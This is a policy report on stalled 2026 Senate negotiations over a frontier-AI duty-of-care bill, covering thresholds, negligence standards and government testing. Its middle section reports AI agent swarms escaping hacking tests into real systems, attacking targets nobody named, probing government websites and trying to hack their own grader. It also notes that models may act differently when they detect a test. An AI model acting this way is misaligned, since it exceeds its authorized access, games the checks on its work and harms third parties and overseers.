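# The Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune talks on a Senate AI safety bill, September 2026

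## The senators, the committee and the events that led to the talks

In September 2026 three US senators, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, tried to agree on a bill about the most serious dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. According to Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, the draft would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. On 10 September Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that the senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week, and that no other AI safety bill stood a chance before 2027. They did not introduce it, and by 29 September the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Both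 Cruz and Klobuchar ruled out committee action before the November election. The senators had not released the draft by then, so what outsiders know of its contents comes from Senate aides, lobbyists and the senators' own statements.

### Three negotiators, and one senator outside the room

Thune, of South Dakota, was the majority leader, who decides which bills come to the floor for a vote. Cruz, of Texas, chaired the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (the Commerce Committee) and decided which bills it took up. Klobuchar, of Minnesota, had neither power, but she might bring Democratic votes and had dealt with Thune before.

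Sens. John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act in November 2023. Companies that deployed "critical-impact" AI systems would have had to assess the risks in detail and certify their own compliance with Commerce Department testing standards, according to Thune's office in *Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill* (2023). A company that discovered it was not complying would have had to tell the department immediately and propose a fix, and the department could have ordered further action. All six original sponsors sat on the Senate Commerce Committee.

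Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that Senate aides said the 2026 draft built on this bill. Judging by press accounts, the connection was fairly loose. The 2023 bill dealt mainly with companies that used AI in sensitive settings, and it relied on them to certify themselves. The draft dealt with the developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and Rozen's sources said that the commerce secretary could have sent government auditors to test their products.

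Maria Cantwell of Washington was the committee's ranking member, its most senior member from the minority party, and a chair who wants a bipartisan bill would ordinarily start with her. Roll Call reported in mid-September that she had given feedback but was not part of the negotiations. This was most likely because Thune already had a Democratic partner on AI in Klobuchar. Cantwell's opposition to the light-touch approach that Cruz championed probably also mattered. She had not been hostile to the earlier Thune-Klobuchar bill, however. The record of U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024) shows that she reported it to the full Senate herself when she chaired the committee.

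Because Maria Cantwell, the committee's ranking member, was not in the talks, an agreement with Klobuchar did not guarantee the support of the committee's Democrats. Cruz could have ended up with a bill that had a Democratic sponsor but that Cantwell still opposed in his own committee. In October she published her own framework and was still outside Thune's negotiations, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

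Klobuchar was also short of time. She was running for governor of Minnesota throughout the talks, and she won on 3 November. MPR News reported in *Amy Klobuchar is Minnesota's next governor. What happens to her Senate seat?* (2026) that she will take office on 4 January 2027. She must leave the Senate to do so, and any bill delayed until the next Congress will then need a new lead Democrat.

### Why the Commerce Committee had the bill

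Cruz's committee oversees the Commerce Department, where the government's AI safety researchers work. Their office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests advanced models for dangers to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and develops voluntary standards. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025.

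CAISI depends on the developers' cooperation because it has no power to compel them. It also has no secure legal basis. In 2024 Cantwell led an attempt to provide one through the Future of AI Innovation Act. The Senate Commerce Committee announced its approval of the bill in *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, but the bill never became law. In 2026 she co-sponsored another bill with the same aim with the Republican Todd Young. The draft would have gone much further than either bill by letting the commerce secretary back the department's requests for information with a legal demand.

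Some lawmakers proposed giving such powers to departments other than Commerce. A bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have placed a testing program in the Energy Department. In the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted to let the Department of Homeland Security order dangerous models shut down. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat with a bipartisan AI bill of her own, preferred Commerce because, she said, the work would happen "out in the open where the public can see it" and not inside the national security agencies. Choosing Commerce also had a practical advantage for Cruz and his colleagues, because the bill would naturally go to the committee where all three negotiators had worked on AI.

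### What a Senate bill has to get through

A bill normally begins in committee, where the chair schedules a markup, the meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. Cruz had been considering a markup of AI bills since at least the summer, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted reports that he was considering 29 July. He had told Politico in June that he wanted bills with "a real chance of passing into law", and that he would first see where the parties could agree. In September he told Roll Call that his committee was working hard on a possible markup, but "the question is, do we get bipartisan agreement?"

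A successful markup guarantees very little, as Thune and Klobuchar had learned from their earlier AI bill. The committee approved that bill on 31 July 2024, according to the timeline kept by Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation. Thune, then in the minority, publicly asked the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, to bring it to the floor "as soon as possible" (Sen. John Thune's office, *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee*, 2024). The bill reached the Senate's calendar only on 18 December and died when that Congress ended in January 2025. By 2026 Thune was majority leader himself, which made him, at least on paper, the most valuable of the three negotiators.

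A simple majority can pass a bill in the Senate, but for most legislation 60 of the 100 senators must first vote to end debate. Republicans had a majority in 2026 but fell well short of 60, so Thune could not have passed the draft without Democrats. The Senate can pass a bill more quickly by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, but a single objection stops it. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills that September, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

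The House of Representatives must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Both steps looked difficult, because the House speaker, Mike Johnson, thought AI companies could regulate themselves, and President Donald Trump said on 14 September that the government already had the powers it needed.

Congress had little time left to pass a bill. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the House planned to sit for only one week before the election of 3 November and the Senate for three. After an election, the old Congress returns for a last session, called the lame duck, until the new members take their seats in January. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to start again. On 29 September, Cruz said the lame duck was the earliest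 time for a markup.

### Cruz's record before the talks

Cruz's earlier work on AI gave little sign that he would support new duties for developers. At the end of 2024, shortly before he took over the committee, he was one of a few Republicans who kept several AI bills out of must-pass legislation, according to Axios (2024). One was the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given a legal basis to the office that houses the Commerce Department's AI safety researchers. The bill had bipartisan sponsors and industry support, but Cruz saw such bills as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. In 2025 he tried to stop states from regulating AI, but the Senate rejected the attempt by 99 votes to 1.

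Cruz followed with his own program in September 2025. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* describes a "light-touch" framework with five pillars: faster innovation, free speech, an end to the patchwork of state rules, action against scams and AI-generated sexual images of children, and a last pillar on bioethics and human dignity. By that account, none of the five dealt with catastrophic risks from frontier models.

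The framework came with a bill, the SANDBOX Act. A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out products under relaxed rules while the authorities watch. Under Cruz's version, a company could ask for a waiver from particular federal regulations, which the government could grant for two years at a time. The company would have to explain how the waiver would benefit customers, efficiency, jobs or innovation, list the foreseeable risks, and say why the benefits outweighed them. An agency that approved the request would have to state how consumers would stay protected. The company would have to report any incident that caused harm, and consumers would keep their right to sue for damages. Each year the White House science office would ask Congress to amend or repeal the rules that the program had shown to be unnecessary for safety.

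NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, applauded the plan. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen thought companies with untested products would get "hall passes" from rules meant to protect the public. Cruz answered that a sandbox "is not a free pass", since companies would still have to follow the same laws as everyone else.

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to others. It is nearly the opposite of the sandbox, in which a company asks the government to lift a rule, because the draft would have had the government ask the company to show that it was being careful. Negotiating over this at all was a considerable shift for Cruz.

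Cruz's position had changed less than it may seem, though. He described the subject of the talks narrowly, as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which would leave most uses of AI alone. Rozen's sources said the draft would also have blocked states from enforcing some of their own AI laws, which Cruz had wanted all along. He may have been willing to accept a narrow federal duty on a handful of companies in return. This is a guess, but it fits his record better than a change of heart does.

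### The incidents, the resignation and the essay

The talks began before the alarm of September. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft text by September 10, and the idea of a slowdown had been spreading inside the industry since the summer. By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They wanted Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. The difficulty, according to Axios, was that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

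A series of incidents followed involving AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own and use tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers test how well these agents can hack, and in several such tests the agents got into real systems outside the test. The worst known case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, had stopped part of its own training by 2 September. About a week later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which one of its Claude models had reached other people's systems during a test. By the end of September, OpenAI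 had disclosed that its agents had accessed or probed US and Australian government websites.

Jacob Coxon's resignation made these reports a political issue. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In early September he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post is limited evidence, since it is one insider's account of what colleagues believe, and they could be wrong. But it got senators' attention in a way that technical reports had not, and Gold described lawmakers as "jolted awake" while Congress was still away from Washington.

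On Saturday 12 September Anthropic's own chief executive also argued, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that this could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The second was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Amodei thought a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

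He also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023, when others called for one, because the models of that time were too weak to show the failures that matter and researchers would have had little to study. Now they would have plenty, he said, and a pause of even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
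- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

None of this meant an end to training or to technical progress, and Amodei said so.

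The replies came the same day. According to *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised evaluators the same access, while Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX builds the Grok models, wrote only "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay. Lau and colleagues point out that neither Musk nor Hassabis made a matching commitment. On the Monday, AI-related stocks fell around the world.

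Some readers distrusted the proposal because it came from Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it now proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He asked whether the industry should be policing itself at all. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organizations wrote to Thune and Schumer. They cited the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers, and asked for binding standards set by the government rather than the companies.

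The case for a law grew stronger after the essay. Amodei had conceded that the companies could not do everything themselves, and the legal difficulty he foresaw arose within a week. Four paying users of AI chatbots filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI business of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. But the companies' promises also gave opponents of a law an argument. "If they want to slow it down, they should," Johnson said on 15 September, arguing that they did not need the government to tell them to.

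## Choosing which AI models are covered and what their developers owe

The negotiators had to decide whom the bill would cover, and press accounts give only a rough answer. Rozen reported on 11 September that it would apply to models "with the most advanced capabilities", but didn't say how those capabilities would be measured. She listed Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies with the most advanced models, but her article three days later listed only Anthropic and OpenAI. These were a reporter's examples and probably don't reflect the draft. Still, the phrase needs a definition, because it leaves open whether Google would be covered, and no text of the draft seems to have been published since the talks stalled.

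The bill would have required developers to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks", meaning risks of mass harm. Press reports gave nuclear and biological weapons as examples, but the aide who gave Rozen those examples was explaining which state laws the bill would displace, so the developers' duty may not have the same limits.

Cruz limited the subject to biological and nuclear threats when he described the talks. Klobuchar described it more broadly, telling Gold that she wanted guardrails for "the risks posed by AI systems", which need not be catastrophic. In a statement to Rozen a day later, she referred to "the greatest risks posed by AI models", which is closer to Cruz's description but could still include cyberattacks and agents that escape their developers' control. Cantwell wanted models tested for whether they could help with sophisticated cyberattacks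 as well as with weapons. Her October framework, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), also covered "other AI harms".

The difference mattered because the summer's hacking incidents, which had alarmed Congress, did not involve biology or nuclear weapons. Read literally, Cruz's words would have left those incidents outside the bill. But a post on X is not a legal definition, and Cruz may have picked the examples that Republicans would find easiest to accept.

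The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, gives a full definition of catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Providing information that anyone could already find elsewhere does not count. The risk of a much worse version of the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident would clearly qualify.

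### Four ways to draw the line

A law can pick out frontier models by the computing power used to train them, what they can do in tests, the size of their developers, or an agency's list. The first two American laws on catastrophic AI risk, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, combine computing power with developer size, as does the FRONTIER Act. The California figures below come from the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

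| Law or bill | Which models | Which developers bear the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, or a copy distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | More than $100 million spent on computing for such models |
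| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |

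Nvidia's H100 was the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and 100,000 of them would need roughly a month to perform 10²⁶ operations. A computing threshold is useful because a developer knows before training starts whether the law will apply. But computing power is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes a worse one each year as developers find ways to get the same ability from less computation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. The published size of the underlying model and its training data suggest that DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train it, about a thirtieth of the threshold. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, makes the problem worse, which is why New York's legislature initially wrote a separate rule for it.

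A fixed threshold can also become too broad, because models far from the frontier will cross it as chips get cheaper. The FRONTIER Act addresses only this problem. It lets a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds but never lower them, although it directs the official to consider efficiency gains, which are the best reason to lower them. California asks its technology department to review the definitions every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027, but the department can only make recommendations to the legislature.

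Testing what a model can do comes closest to Rozen's phrase and to the senators' concerns. But a model can't be tested until it exists, and by then a dangerous one may already be running inside the company. A poor test can miss an ability that a better one would find, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. "Most advanced" is also ambiguous. If it means the best models at a given time, a model that could help build a weapon would no longer be covered once enough better ones appeared, even though it was just as dangerous as before. A fixed level of ability would avoid this, but someone would have to define that level for each kind of danger.

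The argument for choosing developers by revenue and spending is that it leaves small companies alone. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that the bill would reach only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. But a well-funded laboratory can have no sales. Safe Superintelligence, the company of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised $3 billion by 2025 without a product. Spending is a better measure than revenue, but the FRONTIER Act requires both, so a developer could spend billions and stay out of the upper tiers until it had customers.

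An agency's list could take account of all these things and change quickly. The European Union's AI Act works partly this way. It presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risks, and lets the European Commission designate others. But companies will lobby and sue to stay off a list. In 2016 the insurer MetLife got a court to overturn its designation as a threat to financial stability. Another worry in the United States in 2026 was that an administration might list a company out of dislike. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, attributes much of Anthropic's caution about government power to its treatment by "a capricious executive branch".

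The most workable rule would probably require developers to test any model above a low computing threshold and give them further duties depending on the results. It would still miss some dangerous small models, but fewer than the thresholds in the table do.

### What a duty of care is

In ordinary negligence law, an injured person who sues must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury. Drivers owe this duty to other road users, and manufacturers owe it to their customers. It was less clear whether AI developers owe one for what their models do. Reason (2025) pointed to two lawsuits that might resolve the question, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, both over teenagers who killed themselves after forming close relationships with chatbots. The companies in *Garcia* agreed to settle in January 2026, before any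 final ruling.

Under the draft, the commerce secretary would have enforced a statutory duty, and Rozen's sources did not mention any right for injured people to sue. The difference matters because an agency can act before anyone is hurt, whereas a private suit normally requires an injury. Private suits also work badly for catastrophes. No AI company could pay for a trillion dollars of damage, so the threat of damages stops growing once the harm exceeds what the company is worth. After a pandemic, for example, victims might never prove which model had contributed.

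But an agency may choose not to enforce the law, especially if its secretary serves a president hostile to regulation. Injured people can sue developers no matter who is in office, and their lawyers can force a company to hand over internal documents. Some Democrats wanted to make it easier to sue developers for damages, and one in the House released draft legislation to do so in October 2026, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A law can use both methods, but it has to rely mainly on the agency for catastrophic risks.

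Congress already knew the duty of care from the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require online platforms to design their features with reasonable care to prevent listed harms to minors, such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce that duty. The Senate passed the bill by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, and none of the three AI negotiators voted against it. In the summer of 2026 it was still a proposal, by then part of a larger package from Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn that Cruz would reportedly support, as IAPP noted. A duty of care was therefore less foreign to Cruz than his deregulatory record suggests. Civil liberties groups objected that platforms unsure of what was "reasonable" would remove lawful speech to be safe. House Republicans dropped the duty from their version in December 2025, which was a bad sign for a Senate AI bill centered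 on a duty of care.

The closest precedent is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks of "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. An earlier version required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, but the legislature softened this after companies, including Anthropic, complained. The state's attorney general would have enforced the law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous.

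SB 53, its successor, dropped the duty of care and focused on disclosure. Most laws of this kind now do something similar. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state and foreign laws and finds that nearly all require a safety framework, some public disclosure, and steps to assess and reduce risk. A developer can largely comply with these laws by writing a plan and following it, whereas under a duty of care the government could also object that the plan was not good enough.

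### What counts as reasonable

Rozen could not determine what would qualify as "reasonable" under the draft. That word is the most important in the duty, because its meaning determines how much a developer must spend on safety and when it may stop.

The best-known attempt to make the word precise comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is negligent if B is less than P × L. If a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, its burden should be compared with the reduction in probability multiplied by the loss.

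Here is an invented example. A developer could spend $200 million a year on extra safeguards against a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion.

- If the safeguards cut the yearly probability of the catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, they prevent an expected loss of $500 million a year. This is more than they cost, so the duty requires them.
- If they cut it by only 0.01 points, they prevent an expected loss of $100 million, and the developer may leave them out.

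The answer changes at 0.02 percentage points, or one chance in 5,000 a year. No one can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe that finely, because there are no past cases to count and experts' estimates of the total risk differ by far more than 0.02 points. A government auditor and a company's own safety team could study the same model in good faith and reach opposite answers. Two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, Hand conceded that care was the only one of his three factors that could ever be quantified, and that often it could not be.

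The formula also requires heavy spending when losses are this large. Cutting the yearly risk of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point would justify spending $1 billion a year. What a developer owes under the same statute might therefore range from some paperwork to billions of dollars in precautions, depending on how seriously it takes the risk.

Under the FRONTIER Act, independent verifiers would instead assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This test resembles Hand's formula but weighs the whole model rather than one precaution at a time. Suppose the model in the example brings $50 billion a year in benefits and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of the trillion-dollar catastrophe, an expected loss of $10 billion a year. It would pass the House test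 even if its developer had skipped the $200 million safeguard that would have prevented $500 million in expected losses. A duty of care would catch that omission, at least in principle, which is an advantage of the Senate's approach.

### Ways to make the duty clearer

Congress could have told the Commerce Department to write standards defining reasonable care, such as which tests a developer must run and how it must protect a model from theft. Developers would then know what the law required, and the government would not have to win an argument about probabilities each time. ARI and its allies wanted such standards because they thought technology companies could not be trusted to write their own rules. Hashim criticized a bill that Anthropic circulated in October because it would displace state laws and never let the department define a "safe" model, leaving only Congress able to strengthen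 the rules.

The usual objection is that standards go out of date. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the FRONTIER Act for not "baking detailed technical standards into law" and for leaving licensed outside organizations to judge whether a developer's framework was adequate. This is a good argument against putting technical details in the statute, but a weaker one against standards that an agency must keep revising. The FRONTIER Act itself requires the department to set minimum requirements for those frameworks within 180 days and review them at least once a year. Still, a small office might not be able to keep up with the companies.

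A safe harbor would favor developers even more. A company that followed an approved standard would count as having met its duty, whatever happened afterward. Ohio has had a similar law since 2018, which gives businesses that follow recognized cybersecurity standards a defense if they are sued over a data breach. A safe harbor gives companies certainty and a reason to adopt the standard early. But it works only if the standard is good, and a developer that discovers a new danger has no legal reason to do more than the standard requires.

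The danger is greatest if the approved standard is just what the industry already does. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios then, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Frontier AI has only a few developers, all under pressure to release models quickly, so common practice among them is weak evidence of what is reasonable.

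SB 1047 took a middle course, listing factors for a court to consider without making any of them conclusive. They included the quality of a developer's safety plan, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the plans of similar companies. That leaves more uncertainty than companies would like. A presumption might have suited the Senate better. A developer that met the department's current standards would have been presumed careful unless the government could show that it had ignored a danger it knew or should have known about. Developers would have had a clear target, and the government could still have acted on dangers the standards missed.

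## Checking developers: proof on request and government testing

A duty of care does little unless someone checks compliance, and the draft would have given that job to the commerce secretary. Rozen's sources, a Senate aide and a lobbyist, said the secretary could have asked a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could have sent government auditors to test its products. Unlike the defendant in a negligence suit, the company would have had to prove that it was careful, and the auditors could have checked its proof.

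### How a request might have worked

No press report specifies what would prompt the secretary to ask a developer for proof. Congress could require a request before every major release, allow one only after an incident or a whistleblower's complaint, or leave the timing to the secretary. Rozen described a "power to request" proof, which sounds most like the last option. The secretary could then act on an early warning, but could also never ask, or ask one company constantly.

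Developers would want to know in advance whether to expect a request. The White House's own testing program has the same problem, and Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep the tests classified but publish a simple screening criterion, such as a computing threshold, much as export rules for chips rely on public measures like processor speed.

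Nobody has reported what proof the developer would have had to hand over, or what would have happened to a company that refused. The proof might have been a safety plan, the company's own test results, incident records, or access to the model. Britain requires operators of offshore oil platforms to write a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular installation is safe enough. It introduced the rule after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

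An AI developer could write something similar, but its main evidence would often be that testers asked the model for help with a biological weapon and got nothing useful. The model may be unable to help, the testers may have asked badly, or the model may have learned to refuse in a way that a determined user could get around. A company that wants to release the model next week has little reason to investigate thoroughly which explanation is right, and this is the best argument for letting outsiders run their own tests.

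Rozen's sources didn't say which office the auditors would come from, or whether the secretary could send them only after receiving weak proof. They also spoke of testing "products", which may exclude models that a company uses only internally. ARI and its allies asked the Senate for examinations before companies deploy a model "both internally and externally", and complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models. Auditors who had to wait for a product would have arrived too late for those incidents.

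If a model did badly in testing, the bill might have let the government block its release, and the company could have challenged that decision in federal court. The negotiators were still debating how much power the government should have. The reports mention no milder consequence, such as a fine or a deadline for fixing the model, although most failed tests would not justify blocking a release.

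The House's FRONTIER Act does include fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for developers that break its reporting rules, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The spending threshold for the bill's top tier works out to about $9 million a day. One continuing violation would therefore raise such a company's costs by at most 11 percent, which may not be enough to make it delay a valuable release.

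### The testing that already existed

The government was already testing frontier models with the companies' consent. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, when it was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) linked the new agreements to worries about Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model released only to a limited group. It reported that the tests would focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

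The agreements let CAISI examine models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may also provide versions with weaker safeguards or none. Testers need these versions because they can learn little about a model's knowledge from a refusal, and because someone who steals the model can remove its safeguards.

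President Trump set up a separate program by executive order on 2 June. He had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks objected, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. The May version would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and the final one allows 30. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lays out the procedure:

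1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
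4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses early.

The 30 days end when the model goes to the trusted partners, so the government may see a model well over a month before the public does. The Commerce Department has only an advisory role, through NIST. The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, although Cruz wanted the Senate bill to address biological threats, among other dangers.

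Little is known about how the program works in practice. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) wrote that the large companies had read it while most open-source developers had not, and that groups on the left and right wanted it published. By early September federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the secrecy, according to Hale (2026) in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. CBS News reported on 10 September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), that the White House had still not released the framework.

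Outsiders do know that the framework leaves out open models, whose files anyone can download. This excludes China's best-known models, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The exclusion matters less for testing, because the government can download and test an open model without asking anyone.

The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that the president could not have imposed it without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. But companies had reasons to doubt that cooperation was optional. On 12 June the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models. Two weeks later, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to users the government had vetted.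 *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, called the framework voluntary "in name only".

Both episodes happened before the administration finished the framework, so they are weak evidence of how it operates. They do show how a company might feel about declining an invitation to take part.

The senators' draft would have changed the rules around the tests more than the tests themselves. It would have legally required developers to answer, moved the main responsibility from the NSA to the Commerce Department, and made the rules public. A later president could not have ended the program by signing another order.

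### Who should run the tests

According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the fight over the draft is about whether the companies, CAISI, the national laboratories or independent auditors should run the safety tests.

| | Company's own proof | CAISI | National laboratories | Independent auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Complete | Whatever the developer agrees to, or a law requires | The same, with classified facilities for testing | Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer's operations and records |
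| Expertise | Knows the model best, knows less about weapons | Measuring what AI models can do | Nuclear weapons, pathogens, other secret subjects | Company practices, deceptive or escaping agents |
| Staff and budget | By far the most money | Small | Thousands of scientists, most with other work | Depends on fees from a few clients |
| Secrecy | Outsiders see what the company shows them | Can publish general findings | Many results stay classified | Can publish conclusions but not trade secrets |
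| Political pressure | Little, but strong commercial pressure | High, since it answers to the secretary | Moderate, since it depends on federal money | Less from politicians, more from clients |

Asking a developer for proof is the cheapest way to check it and the easiest to abuse. It is still useful, because no outsider could work out everything a developer knows about its own model. A false statement to the government can also be a crime, which makes a signed assurance more credible than a blog post.

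CAISI has the experience and the agreements, and it had industry support. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June, proposed making it the main federal institution for frontier safety. But CAISI is small. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for it, roughly what a developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends on development in a day. Britain's government gave its own AI testing team £100 million at the start. Nobody has reported that the draft included money for more testers, and without them the power to send auditors could rarely have been used.

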